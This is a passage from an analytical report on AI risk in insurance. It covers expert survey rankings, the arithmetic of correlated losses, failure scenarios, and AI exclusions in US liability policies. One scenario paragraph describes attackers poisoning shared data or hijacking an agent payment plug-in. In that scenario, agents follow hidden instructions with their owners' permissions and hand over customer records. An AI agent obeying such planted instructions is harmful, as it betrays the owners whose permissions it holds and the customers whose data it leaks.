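Several of the old entries were close to AI. Besides "AI and big data", the 2025 list had "ethical risks regarding the use of technology", "risks related to smart and autonomous systems", "disruptive technologies" and the future of work. People who might have chosen one of these would probably choose AI if that entry were removed. Under AXA's 2025 scoring, an expert who ranked ethical risks first and AI third would have given AI three points. If a single heading covered both, the same expert would give AI five points without any change of opinion.

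The reasons people gave in 2026 fit this explanation. According to El Español's *Los riesgos ligados a la IA y el cambio climático* (2026), the head of AXA's Spanish foundation said the leading concerns about AI were ethical, such as bias and data protection. A year earlier, respondents could have expressed these concerns under the separate entry for ethics, which had risen seven places among experts in the Americas, to 8th.

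Feelings of vulnerability among people who chose AI also changed less than AI's rank. Among experts who chose it, the share who felt vulnerable to AI in their daily lives rose six points to 60% in 2025, yet AI stayed 4th. In 2026 the share rose five points to 65%, and AI moved to 1st. Among members of the public who chose AI, it rose only one point, to 67%, while AI climbed five places. Unease about AI seems to have grown at about the same pace in both years, so a sudden change of opinion in 2026 is less likely.

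But the revised list probably doesn't explain all of AI's rise. AXA had already reported in 2025 that the risks below climate change were closing the gap, so AI may have needed few extra points to move up. AI also rose eight places in Allianz's separate survey. Among AXA's experts in Europe, AI rose from 5th to 3rd, which a change in the panel's mix of continents cannot explain, though the shorter list could still have contributed.

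The evidence supports a real increase in concern, but does not show that AI would have overtaken climate change on the old list. The actuaries' results have a similar weakness. AI ranked first among emerging risks across all their respondents in 2026, but earlier lists had a broader entry, disruptive technology, which had already ranked first in 2024. Bean and Hall treat the two as one continuing concern with technology, which would make AI's first place less of a break with the past.

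News probably influenced AXA's rankings too. Experts moved energy risks from 8th to 5th during a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. AXA mentions tensions in the Middle East, fears about Ebola and hantavirus, and heatwaves in western Europe as possible influences. It finished the survey before the fires and droughts of July and August 2026, according to Infobae, and climate change might have ranked higher a few months later. According to L'ADN, Brice Teinturier of Ipsos pointed out that climate change's fall to second place doesn't mean people have stopped worrying about it, because a ranking forces respondents to choose between their concerns.

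### Who the respondents are

AXA's survey uses the word "expert" broadly. In 2026, 89% of its experts worked for AXA, and the others came from AXA's professional networks. According to the 2025 edition, the survey included all staff, "rather than only those with expertise in specific areas". Between the two editions, the number of AXA staff on the panel rose from about 2,950 to 3,870, while the number of outsiders fell from about 650 to 480, or from 18% to 11% of the panel.

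The respondents work for the same company, so they read the same internal briefings and experience the same changes at work. AXA was introducing AI into operations across the group, according to an interview in the 2025 report, and some employees may have been thinking of their own jobs. The experts' ranking of AI first is therefore better evidence of what worries a large insurer's staff than of what AI specialists believe. The public's ranking of AI second is valuable because it comes from nationally representative samples rather than one company's staff.

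AI's rank also varied by region among AXA's experts in 2025. It came 2nd in Africa, 3rd in both the Americas and the combined region of Asia, the Pacific and the Middle East, and 5th in Europe. Europeans made up almost half of the panel and Africans under 4%. If every response counts equally, a larger share of non-Europeans would move AI up the overall ranking even if no one's views changed.

In 2026, European experts ranked geopolitical instability first, ahead of climate change and AI. South Korean experts ranked AI first and cybersecurity second, according to 이 (2026), in *기후변화보다 AI가 더 위험"…AXA, 세계 10대 미래 위험 발표*, a Korean news report. According to El Español, Spanish experts ranked AI near the top but the public ranked it only 8th, and 75% of Spaniards felt vulnerable to AI, compared with 67% of people worldwide. If AXA again asked this question only of people who had chosen AI, the Spanish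 figure describes a fairly small group that was more worried than average, so it could be high even though most Spaniards ranked other dangers above AI.

Allianz's regional results vary less, with AI ranked 2nd in the Americas, Asia Pacific, and Africa and the Middle East, and 3rd in Europe. AI is the top risk in several countries, including Australia, Austria, Brazil and Mexico. These national results are less reliable than the global ones because Allianz needs only 15 respondents to publish a country's ranking. With so few people, two or three answers can decide which risk comes first.

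Senior actuaries' answers varied most by type of employer. Bean and Hall found that 35% of those at consulting firms chose AI for 2026 and 53% for three or more years ahead. At life insurers, the shares were 6% and 19%. At property and casualty insurers, which cover damage to buildings, vehicles and businesses, AI missed the top five for 2026 but tied with extreme weather at 18% for the later period. Respondents' work affects their answers, since property insurers pay for storm damage, life insurers hold large investments that lose value in a crash, and consultants sell software and advice that AI could replace.

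The groups are very small, however. The published percentages fit about 17 consultants and 16 people at life insurers, so the 53% was nine people and the 19% was three. Property and casualty insurers employed 40% of the senior group, and their lower concern about AI reduced AI's overall share. If the group had included as many consultants as people at property and casualty insurers, AI would have had a larger lead for the later period and would probably also have been among the leading risks for 2026.

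### The surveys side by side

The table includes the World Economic Forum's severity ranking for comparison. If a survey's previous edition ranked AI under the same heading, that rank is in brackets.

| Survey | What respondents judged | Horizon | AI's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXA, experts, 2026 | Impact on society; five of 20 risks | 5 to 10 years | 1st (4th) |
| AXA, public, 2026 | Impact on society; five of 20 risks | 5 to 10 years | 2nd (7th) |
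| Allianz, 2026 | Most important risks for one industry; up to three | Year ahead | 2nd (10th) |
| Bean and Hall, senior group, 2026 | Greatest impact on own organisation; one of 17 risks | 2026 | Joint 4th |
| Bean and Hall, senior group, 2026 | Greatest impact on own organisation; one of 17 risks | Three or more years ahead | 1st |
| PwC, insurance professionals, 2025 | Most urgent threats to the insurance industry | 2 to 3 years | Top three |
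| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Severity of impact on the world; all 33 risks rated | 2 years | 30th (31st) |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Severity of impact on the world; all 33 risks rated | 10 years | 5th (6th) |

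## Insurers' scenarios for one AI failure that causes many losses

To decide how much cover to sell, an insurer needs to estimate how many of its customers a single AI failure could affect and how much each would claim, and survey rankings are of little help with this. Insurers, brokers and catastrophe modelling firms have described several such failures, and a few have put figures on them.

### The arithmetic of accumulation

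Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an AI failure in any year. The insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, totaling $100 million. If the losses are independent, meaning that one firm's loss doesn't make another's more or less likely, the total will usually be close to that. Its standard deviation, a measure of its typical distance from the average, is about $10 million. An insurer that charged each firm $13,000 would collect $130 million, enough to pay every claim in all but one year in several hundred.

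Correlation changes this. The variance of the total, which is the square of the standard deviation, is:

Variance = n × p(1 − p) × L² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of firms, p is each firm's chance of a loss, L is the size of the loss and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two firms' losses. If ρ is 1, either every firm has a loss or none does. If ρ is 0, the losses are independent, the bracket equals 1 and the standard deviation is $9.95 million. If ρ is 0.01, the bracket is 100.99 and the standard deviation rises tenfold to about $100 million, as much as the expected claims.

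In this example, a correlation of 0.01 means that when one firm has a loss, each other firm's chance of a loss is about 2% instead of 1%. This effect is small for any one pair of firms, but 10,000 firms form almost 50 million pairs, and the formula adds up the effect over all of them.

| Correlation between any two firms | Standard deviation with 10,000 firms (average claims $100 million) | Standard deviation with 1 million firms (average claims $10 billion) |
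|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $100 million |
| 0.001 | $33 million | $3.1 billion |
| 0.01 | $100 million | $10 billion |
| 1 | $995 million | $99.5 billion |

Growth normally makes an insurer safer. If losses are independent, having a hundred times as many customers would reduce the standard deviation from 10% of average claims to 1%. But if customers' losses have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation stays at about 100% of average claims however many customers the insurer adds.

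In the extreme case, where one shared model causes every loss, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. Average claims are still $100 million a year, but the $130 million in premiums would cover only 1.3% of a $10 billion payout.

Even if an insurer knows the correlation between firms' losses, it cannot tell how bad its worst year could be. Suppose one portfolio has a 50% chance each year that 2% of its firms have a loss, at a total cost of $200 million, and otherwise has no losses. In another portfolio, about 97 firms have a loss in a normal year, but once in a thousand years on average a shared failure hits about 3,200 firms and costs $3.2 billion. Both portfolios have average claims of about $100 million a year and a correlation of about 0.01. The first insurer needs a little over $200 million to cover its worst year, while the second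 needs more than $3 billion.

Insurers already cover some correlated losses, such as those from storms and earthquakes. They limit how much they insure in one place, spread risk across distant regions such as Florida and Japan, and pass part of it to reinsurers. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argues that flaws in widely used AI models can cause losses across industries and regions, with less clear limits in space and time than natural catastrophes have, Insurance Business reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

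Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told a US Senate subcommittee that if AI set off job losses, market turmoil and liability claims together, insurers would struggle to price or reinsure the combined risk with their existing methods (*Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*, 2025).

### From a failure to a claim

*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026), an article on research by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, describes two ways that losses from AI can be linked. The first is concentration, in which a disruption at one shared supplier affects many firms at once. The second is correlation, in which separate systems fail in similar ways because their data, design or decision logic is alike, even if they come from different suppliers.

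An outage at a model provider is the simplest example of concentration. Suppose thousands of retailers use one company's model to answer customers and process returns. When the provider's servers fail, the work stops, and each retailer claims its lost income on its cyber policy. Swiss Re's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) lists this as non-physical business interruption, meaning lost income without property damage. CyberCube also includes revocation, in which customers could lose access to a model that still works.

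How long an outage lasts matters as much as how many firms it hits. According to cash.ch, Swiss Re believes a payment system outage would become systemic if it lasted long enough to impair liquidity and payment processing. Allianz Commercial, Allianz's corporate insurance arm, uses the term "AI-dependency loss" for a related case in which AI does not cause the initial event. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) explains that a company that relies on AI and has no workable fallback may take longer to recover from some other disruption, or pay more to do so.

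A faulty update can do more damage than an outage because the service keeps running. Suppose a provider releases a version of its model that sometimes misreads the decimal point on invoices. Every accounting firm whose software switches to that version starts making the same mistake, and nobody notices until clients complain about wrong payments. The clients claim against the accountants, whose professional indemnity insurance (called errors and omissions cover in the United States) pays for harm caused by poor advice or services. If the accountants also overpaid their own suppliers, they might have no cover for that loss. CyberCube points out that many policies would cover harm a company does to others through AI, but perhaps not harm it does to itself.

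Competition between attackers and defenders may also make faulty updates to ordinary software more dangerous. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026), an Italian article on the Zurich research, explains that AI helps people find software flaws faster, which pushes organisations to update the same systems at the same time. Companies that install a patch within hours instead of waiting a week have less chance to learn whether it has caused problems for others.

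The same wrong advice can also reach thousands of people without any common event. Many employers might use different recruitment tools that all mark down older applicants because the tools learned from similar records. Each rejected applicant would have a separate complaint against a separate employer. According to Cueto, Zurich expects such patterns to appear gradually through claims, complaints, lawsuits and regulatory action. An insurer might therefore pay hundreds of claims on employment policies before realising that they share a cause. Even an error rate of 0.1% produces 10,000 mistakes in 10 million decisions.

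In the next scenario, an attacker tampers with a component that many AI systems share, for example by planting false information in a database that thousands of models use or by taking control of a plug-in that agents use to send payments. The agents would then follow the attacker's instructions, using the permissions their owners had given them. CyberCube observes that cyber policies distinguish between malicious and accidental acts, and that AI blurs this distinction. An agent that hands over customer records may have followed a criminal's hidden instructions or merely misinterpreted a request from its owner. The owner's cover may depend on which happened, even though the harm to customers is the same.

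Finally, criminals can use AI to attack software that has nothing to do with AI. CyberCube expects the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation to shrink from months to hours. It also expects AI coding tools to make the same code libraries ubiquitous, so one flaw would expose more systems to attack.

Marsh, another insurance broker, says its clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May. Two fortnights are a small sample. Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's US and Canadian cyber practice, attributed "a significant number" to AI, according to Reuters' *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*. She also said companies were taking longer to contain attacks.

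The table shows which lines of insurance each failure would be most likely to affect. Technology errors and omissions insurance is professional cover for technology suppliers. Directors and officers cover pays when shareholders or others sue a company's leaders.

| Failure | Lines most exposed | How claims would probably arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Outage of a model provider | Cyber; technology errors and omissions | Together, within days |
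| Faulty update to a shared model | Professional indemnity; technology errors and omissions; product liability if the model controls machines | In a wave once customers notice the errors |
| Same wrong advice from many systems | Professional indemnity; employment practices; directors and officers | One by one, over years |
| Compromised model or agent tool | Cyber; crime; technology errors and omissions | Together or gradually, depending on when firms detect it |
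| AI-assisted attack on common software | Cyber; crime; directors and officers if shareholders sue | Over days or weeks |

One AI failure can also trigger several policies held by the same company. Aon concluded this from a review of about 300 AI-related legal cases, according to *Yapay zekâ sigortası gündemde*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. An AI agent that sends customer data to the wrong person could lead to a cyber claim. If investors then accuse the board of poor supervision, the company may also claim on its directors and officers policy. An insurer that adds up its exposure separately for each line of insurance would miss this link.

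### What the published scenarios assume

Aon warned in November 2026 that growing reliance on AI could expose insurers to new systemic risks, and pointed to failures at major technology providers (Visavadia, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*, 2026). TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises* describes the five risk categories in Aon's AI risk report. Two are closely related to this danger: dependence on outside AI services, and the compromise of models and the data they use. The others are fraud, staff use of unapproved AI tools, and legal or reputational harm.

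Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. A failure in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at once would be harder for them. Even claims of $50,000 each from 10,000 firms would total $500 million, and claims of $1 million each would total $10 billion.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents, gives a much larger estimate. Its report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage and cost the economy trillions of dollars in all. The direct damage would be about six times the $16.6 billion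 in premiums that cyber insurers worldwide will collect in 2026, according to a forecast cited by Reuters. However, uninsured companies and insurers in other lines would bear much of that damage.

AIUC's scenario reaches trillions in losses because it assumes that insurers withdraw cover, businesses become more reluctant to use AI, and investors move their money elsewhere. These reactions are all plausible but not certain. A company that has rebuilt its customer service around AI may not be able to switch back cheaply, and some insurers may charge more instead of withdrawing cover. The figure for direct damage is therefore more useful for comparing AI with a hurricane or an earthquake.

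Some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance, PYMNTS reports. AIUC does sell such insurance, so its assumptions should be examined, but that does not make the figure wrong. Its co-founder Rajiv Dattani argues that larger companies have held back from using AI because of legal liability and need someone to quantify and manage the risk first.

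*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also covers "AI CAT" scenarios that go far beyond ordinary business losses, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and loss of control. AIUC thinks insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, but that these extreme risks would need other arrangements. The options include a mutual insurer owned by the developers of the most advanced models, government backstops and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens.

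Swiss Re suggests in *AI and supply chains open new pathways to systemic stress* (2026) that the severity of the next systemic crisis may depend less on the size of the first shock than on where it hits. A modest fault at a supplier that everybody uses could cost more than a severe one at a supplier with few customers. Swiss Re's 2025 SONAR report classes digital technology as one of five structural risks, which already shape the insurance market, rather than as an emerging risk. It rates the impact as high and calls the risk "mostly a liability insurance story". This suggests many claims would resemble the slow wave of wrong advice more than the sudden outage.

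AI could also weaken insurers through their investments. Swiss Re thinks markets will probably reprice AI companies gradually and unevenly, not in one sudden correction. But if a major AI failure did cause a crash, insurers would face many claims just as the shares and bonds they hold to pay those claims lost value.

Zurich and the University of St. Gallen offer a way to decide which of these scenarios private insurers can handle. According to Cueto, they sort AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. The first zone contains limited, understandable losses that existing products can in principle cover, such as when a chatbot promises a refund that does not exist. The second contains failures with an identifiable cause that can affect many companies at once, such as a provider's outage. The third contains errors that are hard to explain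 or for which liability is unclear. The fourth contains systemic risks whose scale and causes hardly anyone could determine in advance.

Insurers can reasonably assume that losses are independent in the first zone, but in the second they need to estimate the correlation between losses. In the third, even the chance and cost of a single loss are uncertain, and in the fourth the formula has almost no reliable inputs. Zurich thinks especially large losses may need partnerships between governments and insurers, like those some countries have for natural catastrophes and terrorism.

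The zones are a useful framework, but they come from 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. They show how experienced insurance managers sort these risks, but not how much money belongs in each zone. Zurich also expects risks to move between zones as companies adopt AI, improve their controls and get better at recovering. Zurich's own paper, *How do we navigate a safe AI transformation*, makes the same point about cyber risk, where better data and more experience have changed what insurers can cover.

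### What could keep losses from coinciding

Most failures of a shared AI model would cause losses for only some of its users, because companies can give the same model different tasks, data and permissions. A model that starts to misread medical dosages would be a serious problem for a hospital but wouldn't affect a travel agency. Suppose 10,000 firms use the model, 20% use it for the affected task, and a quarter of those lose $1 million each because they don't catch the error in time. The total loss is 10,000 × 0.20 × 0.25 × $1 million, or $500 million, compared with $10 billion if every firm lost $1 million.

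The second of those shares depends mainly on human checks, which may be weaker than they look. In *The Flattening*, an essay for a University of Cambridge risk prize, Hatmi (2026) argues that employees defer to AI even when it is wrong, so they make the same mistakes at the same time. He adds that hiring with AI may give companies staff who think alike and so overlook the same errors. If staff missed three-quarters of the errors in the example instead of a quarter, the total would be $1.5 billion.

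Companies may also use one AI agent to check another. Chierici argues in *Scaling sameness* that this helps less if both run on the same model, because they are then in effect the same agent. They may agree only because both have made the same mistake.

A fallback model from another provider is good protection against an outage if the company has tested the switch. Zurich recommends that companies check whether they can keep critical work going, override AI decisions or change to an alternative during a disruption. But if thousands of companies plan to fall back on the same provider, it may not have enough capacity for them all.

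A fallback model helps less against errors that several models share. Insurance Business reports in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* that Gallagher Re worries developers may be making their models more alike by all trying to raise their scores on the same narrow tests. This concern is plausible, but models built to do well on the same tests don't necessarily fail on the same questions. An insurer could check by giving several models the same realistic tasks and counting how often they make the same mistake.

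According to Actuarial Review, some academics, including Tom Johansmeyer, argue that cyber events differ from other systemic risks because they are reversible, which lowers the maximum possible loss. A company can restore its files from a backup, for example, but not a burnt factory. Jess Fung of the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter points out that some AI mishaps cause irreparable harm. The reversibility argument therefore applies well to an outage, less well to a wrongly refused job or a leaked medical record, and hardly at all to an injury.

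Insurers can also limit their losses by contract. The Royal Gazette reports that Gallagher Re advises reinsurers to treat AI as a peril that affects the whole market and to set aggregation limits, which cap what they pay when many claims share a cause. A cap makes the insurer's worst year predictable but leaves losses above the cap with its customers.

### Whether anyone has calibrated the scenarios

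Insurers calibrate a model by adjusting it until its results match recorded losses. They can do this for house fires because they have decades of claims. Kalinich told senators that actuarial models have too little historical loss data for insurers to confidently underwrite some important AI exposures, including deepfakes, invented answers and faults in autonomous robots. EconoFact also reports that insurers lack reliable data on large AI losses.

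Recorded losses are small compared with those in the scenarios. Allianz Commercial has tracked claims over alleged defects in AI safety systems in cars and over allegedly misleading statements to investors about AI. IT-Online reports that Allianz expects these could cost the insurance industry around $100 million in total, and that AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers in Allianz's claims data. AIUC's catastrophe scenario would cost about a thousand times that $100 million.

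Allianz believes that confirmed claims understate losses involving AI. Insurers often find it hard to tell whether AI contributed to a loss, and may record it under cyber, crime or product liability. The true total is therefore probably higher, but it is unclear by how much. Losses from outages are also uncertain. Munich Re cited a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider as evidence of systemic exposure, and industry estimates of the losses range from $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Insurance Business. Forecasts of future losses must be at least as uncertain, since estimates for an event that has already happened differ by a factor of three.

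Better claims records would improve estimates of everyday AI losses but might reveal little about rare shared failures. In the portfolio with a once-in-a-thousand-years failure, an insurer with 20 years of perfect records would have a 98% chance of seeing none. It would count about 97 claims a year and could easily conclude that they were independent. Kalinich recommends Bayesian models, which start from an assumption and revise it as claims come in. These suit a technology that changes quickly, but 20 years without a shared failure would barely change an estimate of one in a thousand.

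Modellers can instead estimate the parts of a scenario separately, just as earthquake models draw on geology as well as past claims. They would need to know which companies use a model, for which tasks, and how often staff catch its errors. CyberCube explains that this information is hard to get. A scan from outside can show that a company uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but cannot easily show what for. Insurers can ask, but companies change their use of AI so fast that even honest answers are likely to be wrong or incomplete. CyberCube therefore expects insurers to need more frequent observation from inside the company, with its consent.

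## What insurers cover and exclude

Policy wording is good evidence of how insurers judge AI, because a badly worded policy can cost an insurer hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas a wrong loss scenario costs it little. In 2026, dozens of US insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies, while a few specialists sold modest amounts of cover for it.

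### Silent AI and silent cyber

Most of the AI losses that insurers cover today fall under policies that don't mention AI, an exposure known as silent AI. A warehouse company's liability policy, for example, may cover injuries to visitors even if an AI model plans the forklifts' routes, because nobody considered that possibility when writing the policy. The insurer may then have to pay for a risk it didn't account for when setting the premium.

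The term comes from "silent cyber". In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread through companies worldwide, and some of them claimed on property policies that did not clearly address cyberattacks. The drug company Merck fought its insurers over about $1.4 billion because they argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. The two sides settled in January 2024, a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. By then Lloyd's of London, the insurance marketplace, had ordered its members to state in each policy whether it covered cyber losses.

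AI is harder to separate from other causes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or just part of the background. Each description can lead to a different policy. For instance, a cyber policy may cover the acts of a "user", but an AI agent may not count as one.

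Even when a policy applies, the payout can depend on how the insurer counts the claims. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, note that repeated errors by one AI tool could count as one claim or many. Suppose an accountant's AI tool gives 500 clients the same wrong advice and each loses $20,000. The accountant must pay the first $50,000 of each claim, and the insurer then pays up to $1 million. The insurer pays $1 million if the errors count as one claim, but nothing if they count as 500, because each loss is below $50,000.

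The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers cover is silent, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a similar figure for AI agents from AIUC's report. Aon's Kevin Kalinich co-wrote that report, so the two figures may be the same estimate.

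### The three standard exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that insurers across the United States use. In July 2025 it published endorsements (policy amendments) that exclude generative AI from January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone, damages their property, or commits a "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation.

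| Endorsement | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI | A claim it could bar |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A shop's chatbot gives a customer dangerous instructions for a heater, which starts a fire |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advertisement makes false accusations against a competitor |
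| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work | A deck collapses after the job is finished because the builder used a wrong AI-generated measurement |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the Big “I”, the US association of independent insurance agents. This definition could include almost any chatbot or writing assistant. The words "arising out of" are also broad. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, explains that a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does everything else by hand could lose cover if that estimate contributes to a later claim.

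The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote its own, broader exclusion, which bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a plaintiff's lawyer could strip a company of its cover by mentioning AI in a complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Verisk is also considering exclusions for AI agents.

The three ISO forms do not affect cyber or professional indemnity policies, which would probably receive most claims from a model provider's outage or a faulty update. An insurer could attach CG 40 47 to every general liability policy it sells and still face much of the accumulation risk from such events.

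### Filing an exclusion and using it

More than 60 groups of property and casualty insurers have filed AI exclusions, according to CSIS. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 records of such filings by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were already in force. The records are state-level filings, not policies, so one insurer can account for dozens by filing in many states.

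Insuraviews, a firm that tracks insurance filings, found that seven insurers made over 60% of the generative AI filings from 1 January to 21 April 2026. Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28% (Big “I”, *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*). A few months later, AXA's staff ranked AI as the greatest emerging risk.

State regulators have raised few objections to AI exclusions. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing the news site The Information, reports that they approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland. Insuraviews gives an approval rate of just over 41%, but a refusal rate below 1%. If the other filings were still pending, regulators had approved more than 97% of those they had decided. Most refusals were for overly broad wording, missing definitions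 or conflicts with state law.

Insurers do not have to use a form they have permission to use. AI Central reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion. An AIG spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. Some filings may therefore be routine and show little about how an insurer judges AI.

George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI insurance that the exclusions make more attractive, predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. The rollout was still limited by November 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The lawyer Alana McMullin said that nobody may know how widely insurers use the forms until more policies come up for renewal (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes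 Omnipresent*).

### Why insurers want to exclude AI

One explanation is that insurers fear correlated losses. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, and concluded that dependence on a few models is the clearest new problem for insurability. Some of the other threats are familiar but have a new cause.

The ISO forms are poorly designed for shared failures, however, because they exclude a defamatory remark by one shop's chatbot just as they exclude a fault that injures people at thousands of companies. An insurer mainly worried about shared failures could instead cap its total payout for failures of any one model, and would probably start with its cyber policies. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions in the Insuraviews data were in umbrella and excess policies, which pay after a customer's basic cover runs out. Insurers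 selling these policies have reason to fear one very large court award as well as many simultaneous claims.

The other explanation is that insurers don't yet know what they are covering. AIG described generative AI in a filing as a "wide-ranging technology" and said that related claims would probably increase over time. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re's finding that general liability insurers do not currently model, underwrite or price AI risks. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and acknowledged that most answers were based on opinion rather than data, because insurers often can't tell whether a customer uses AI.

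The law is also unsettled. The number of US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo, though a percentage that large usually means there were few cases at the start. CSIS also points to the range of AI losses, from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These cases have little in common beyond AI, and an insurer could narrow the range considerably by pricing misleading chatbots separately from copyright.

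Insurers may also have a commercial reason for excluding AI losses. They first excluded cyber losses and then sold separate policies for them. National Law Review describes exclusions as a middle way between covering AI without charging for it and refusing customers who use it.

The second explanation fits the general liability exclusions better, since they apply to the technology, however many customers one event affects. It also fits AIG's decision to get approval without using it. But the two explanations overlap, because insurers that lack claims data also cannot measure how strongly losses are correlated.

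The broker Marsh argues that the exclusions will make the uncertainty worse. Its chief executive, John Doyle, said in October 2026 that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's brokerage business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and increase disputes. Marsh will recommend that clients look elsewhere if an insurer imposes such exclusions.

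Studer mainly argues that AI will become so much a part of ordinary business that nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. Suppose a delivery firm uses AI to plan its routes, and a tired driver hits a cyclist on a road the software chose. The firm would blame the driver's tiredness and claim on its policy, while the insurer could say that the accident arose out of AI. Chubb, one of the insurers that filed exclusions, says in its guide *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* that showing exactly why an AI system reached a decision can be difficult, which raises legal costs. An insurer trying to prove that an exclusion applies could have the same difficulty.

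Marsh represents insurance buyers, who benefit when old policies cover new risks at no extra charge, but its objection is still strong. The Merck case depended on how broadly an exclusion applied, and AI will probably be involved in far more everyday accidents than cyberattacks are. However, policies that don't mention AI also lead to disputes. CSIS proposes making insurers declare, for each line of insurance, whether they cover AI, exclude it or leave the question open, much as Lloyd's required for cyber. That would reduce confusion, although some insurers would respond by excluding AI.

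### The cover insurers sell

Some insurers cover AI explicitly. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered a product called aiSure since 2018. Munich Re agrees a target with the customer, such as an error rate, and pays if the model does worse. A Munich Re spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that its policy for errors by AI models has limits of up to $50 million.

Several newer specialists have backing from Lloyd's. Armilla covers invented answers, underperformance and regulatory breaches, up to $25 million per customer. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover for AI agents, but customers must first pass an audit and then undergo outside tests every quarter. Testudo covers lawsuits over AI output, including injury claims, but when it announced the product it excluded developers and companies that customise models. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026.

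This cover has gaps. Bloomberg Law reports that some policies insure only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. A company whose supplier replaces the model every few months might struggle to keep the first kind of policy valid. AXA XL, AXA's division for large companies, launched an endorsement for firms that develop or run their own generative models, but it does not cover customers of services such as ChatGPT. Trades Coverage found no separate product from state-licensed insurers that would restore the cover building contractors lose under the ISO forms.

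In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI threats, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Stated willingness to pay is weaker evidence of demand than purchases, and 10% extra may be too little if insurers cannot estimate the losses.

The largest developers have the greatest difficulty finding enough cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay a copyright settlement five times that size from its own funds. Lewin-Smith told the Wall Street Journal that these companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

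Developers limit their liability through contracts instead. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at what that customer paid in the previous 12 months, although it separately protects customers against some intellectual property claims. A firm that pays $60,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. It would have to claim the rest on its own insurance, which may now exclude AI, or bear the loss itself.

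### What a capped policy says about catastrophe

Because every policy has a limit, its price reflects only part of the harm a disaster could cause. Ignoring any deductible, the insurer pays the loss or the limit, whichever is smaller. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million in harm, and another has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion. With a $50 million limit, the insurer expects to pay $500,000 a year in both cases, although the expected annual harm is $1 million for the first developer and $1 billion for the second.

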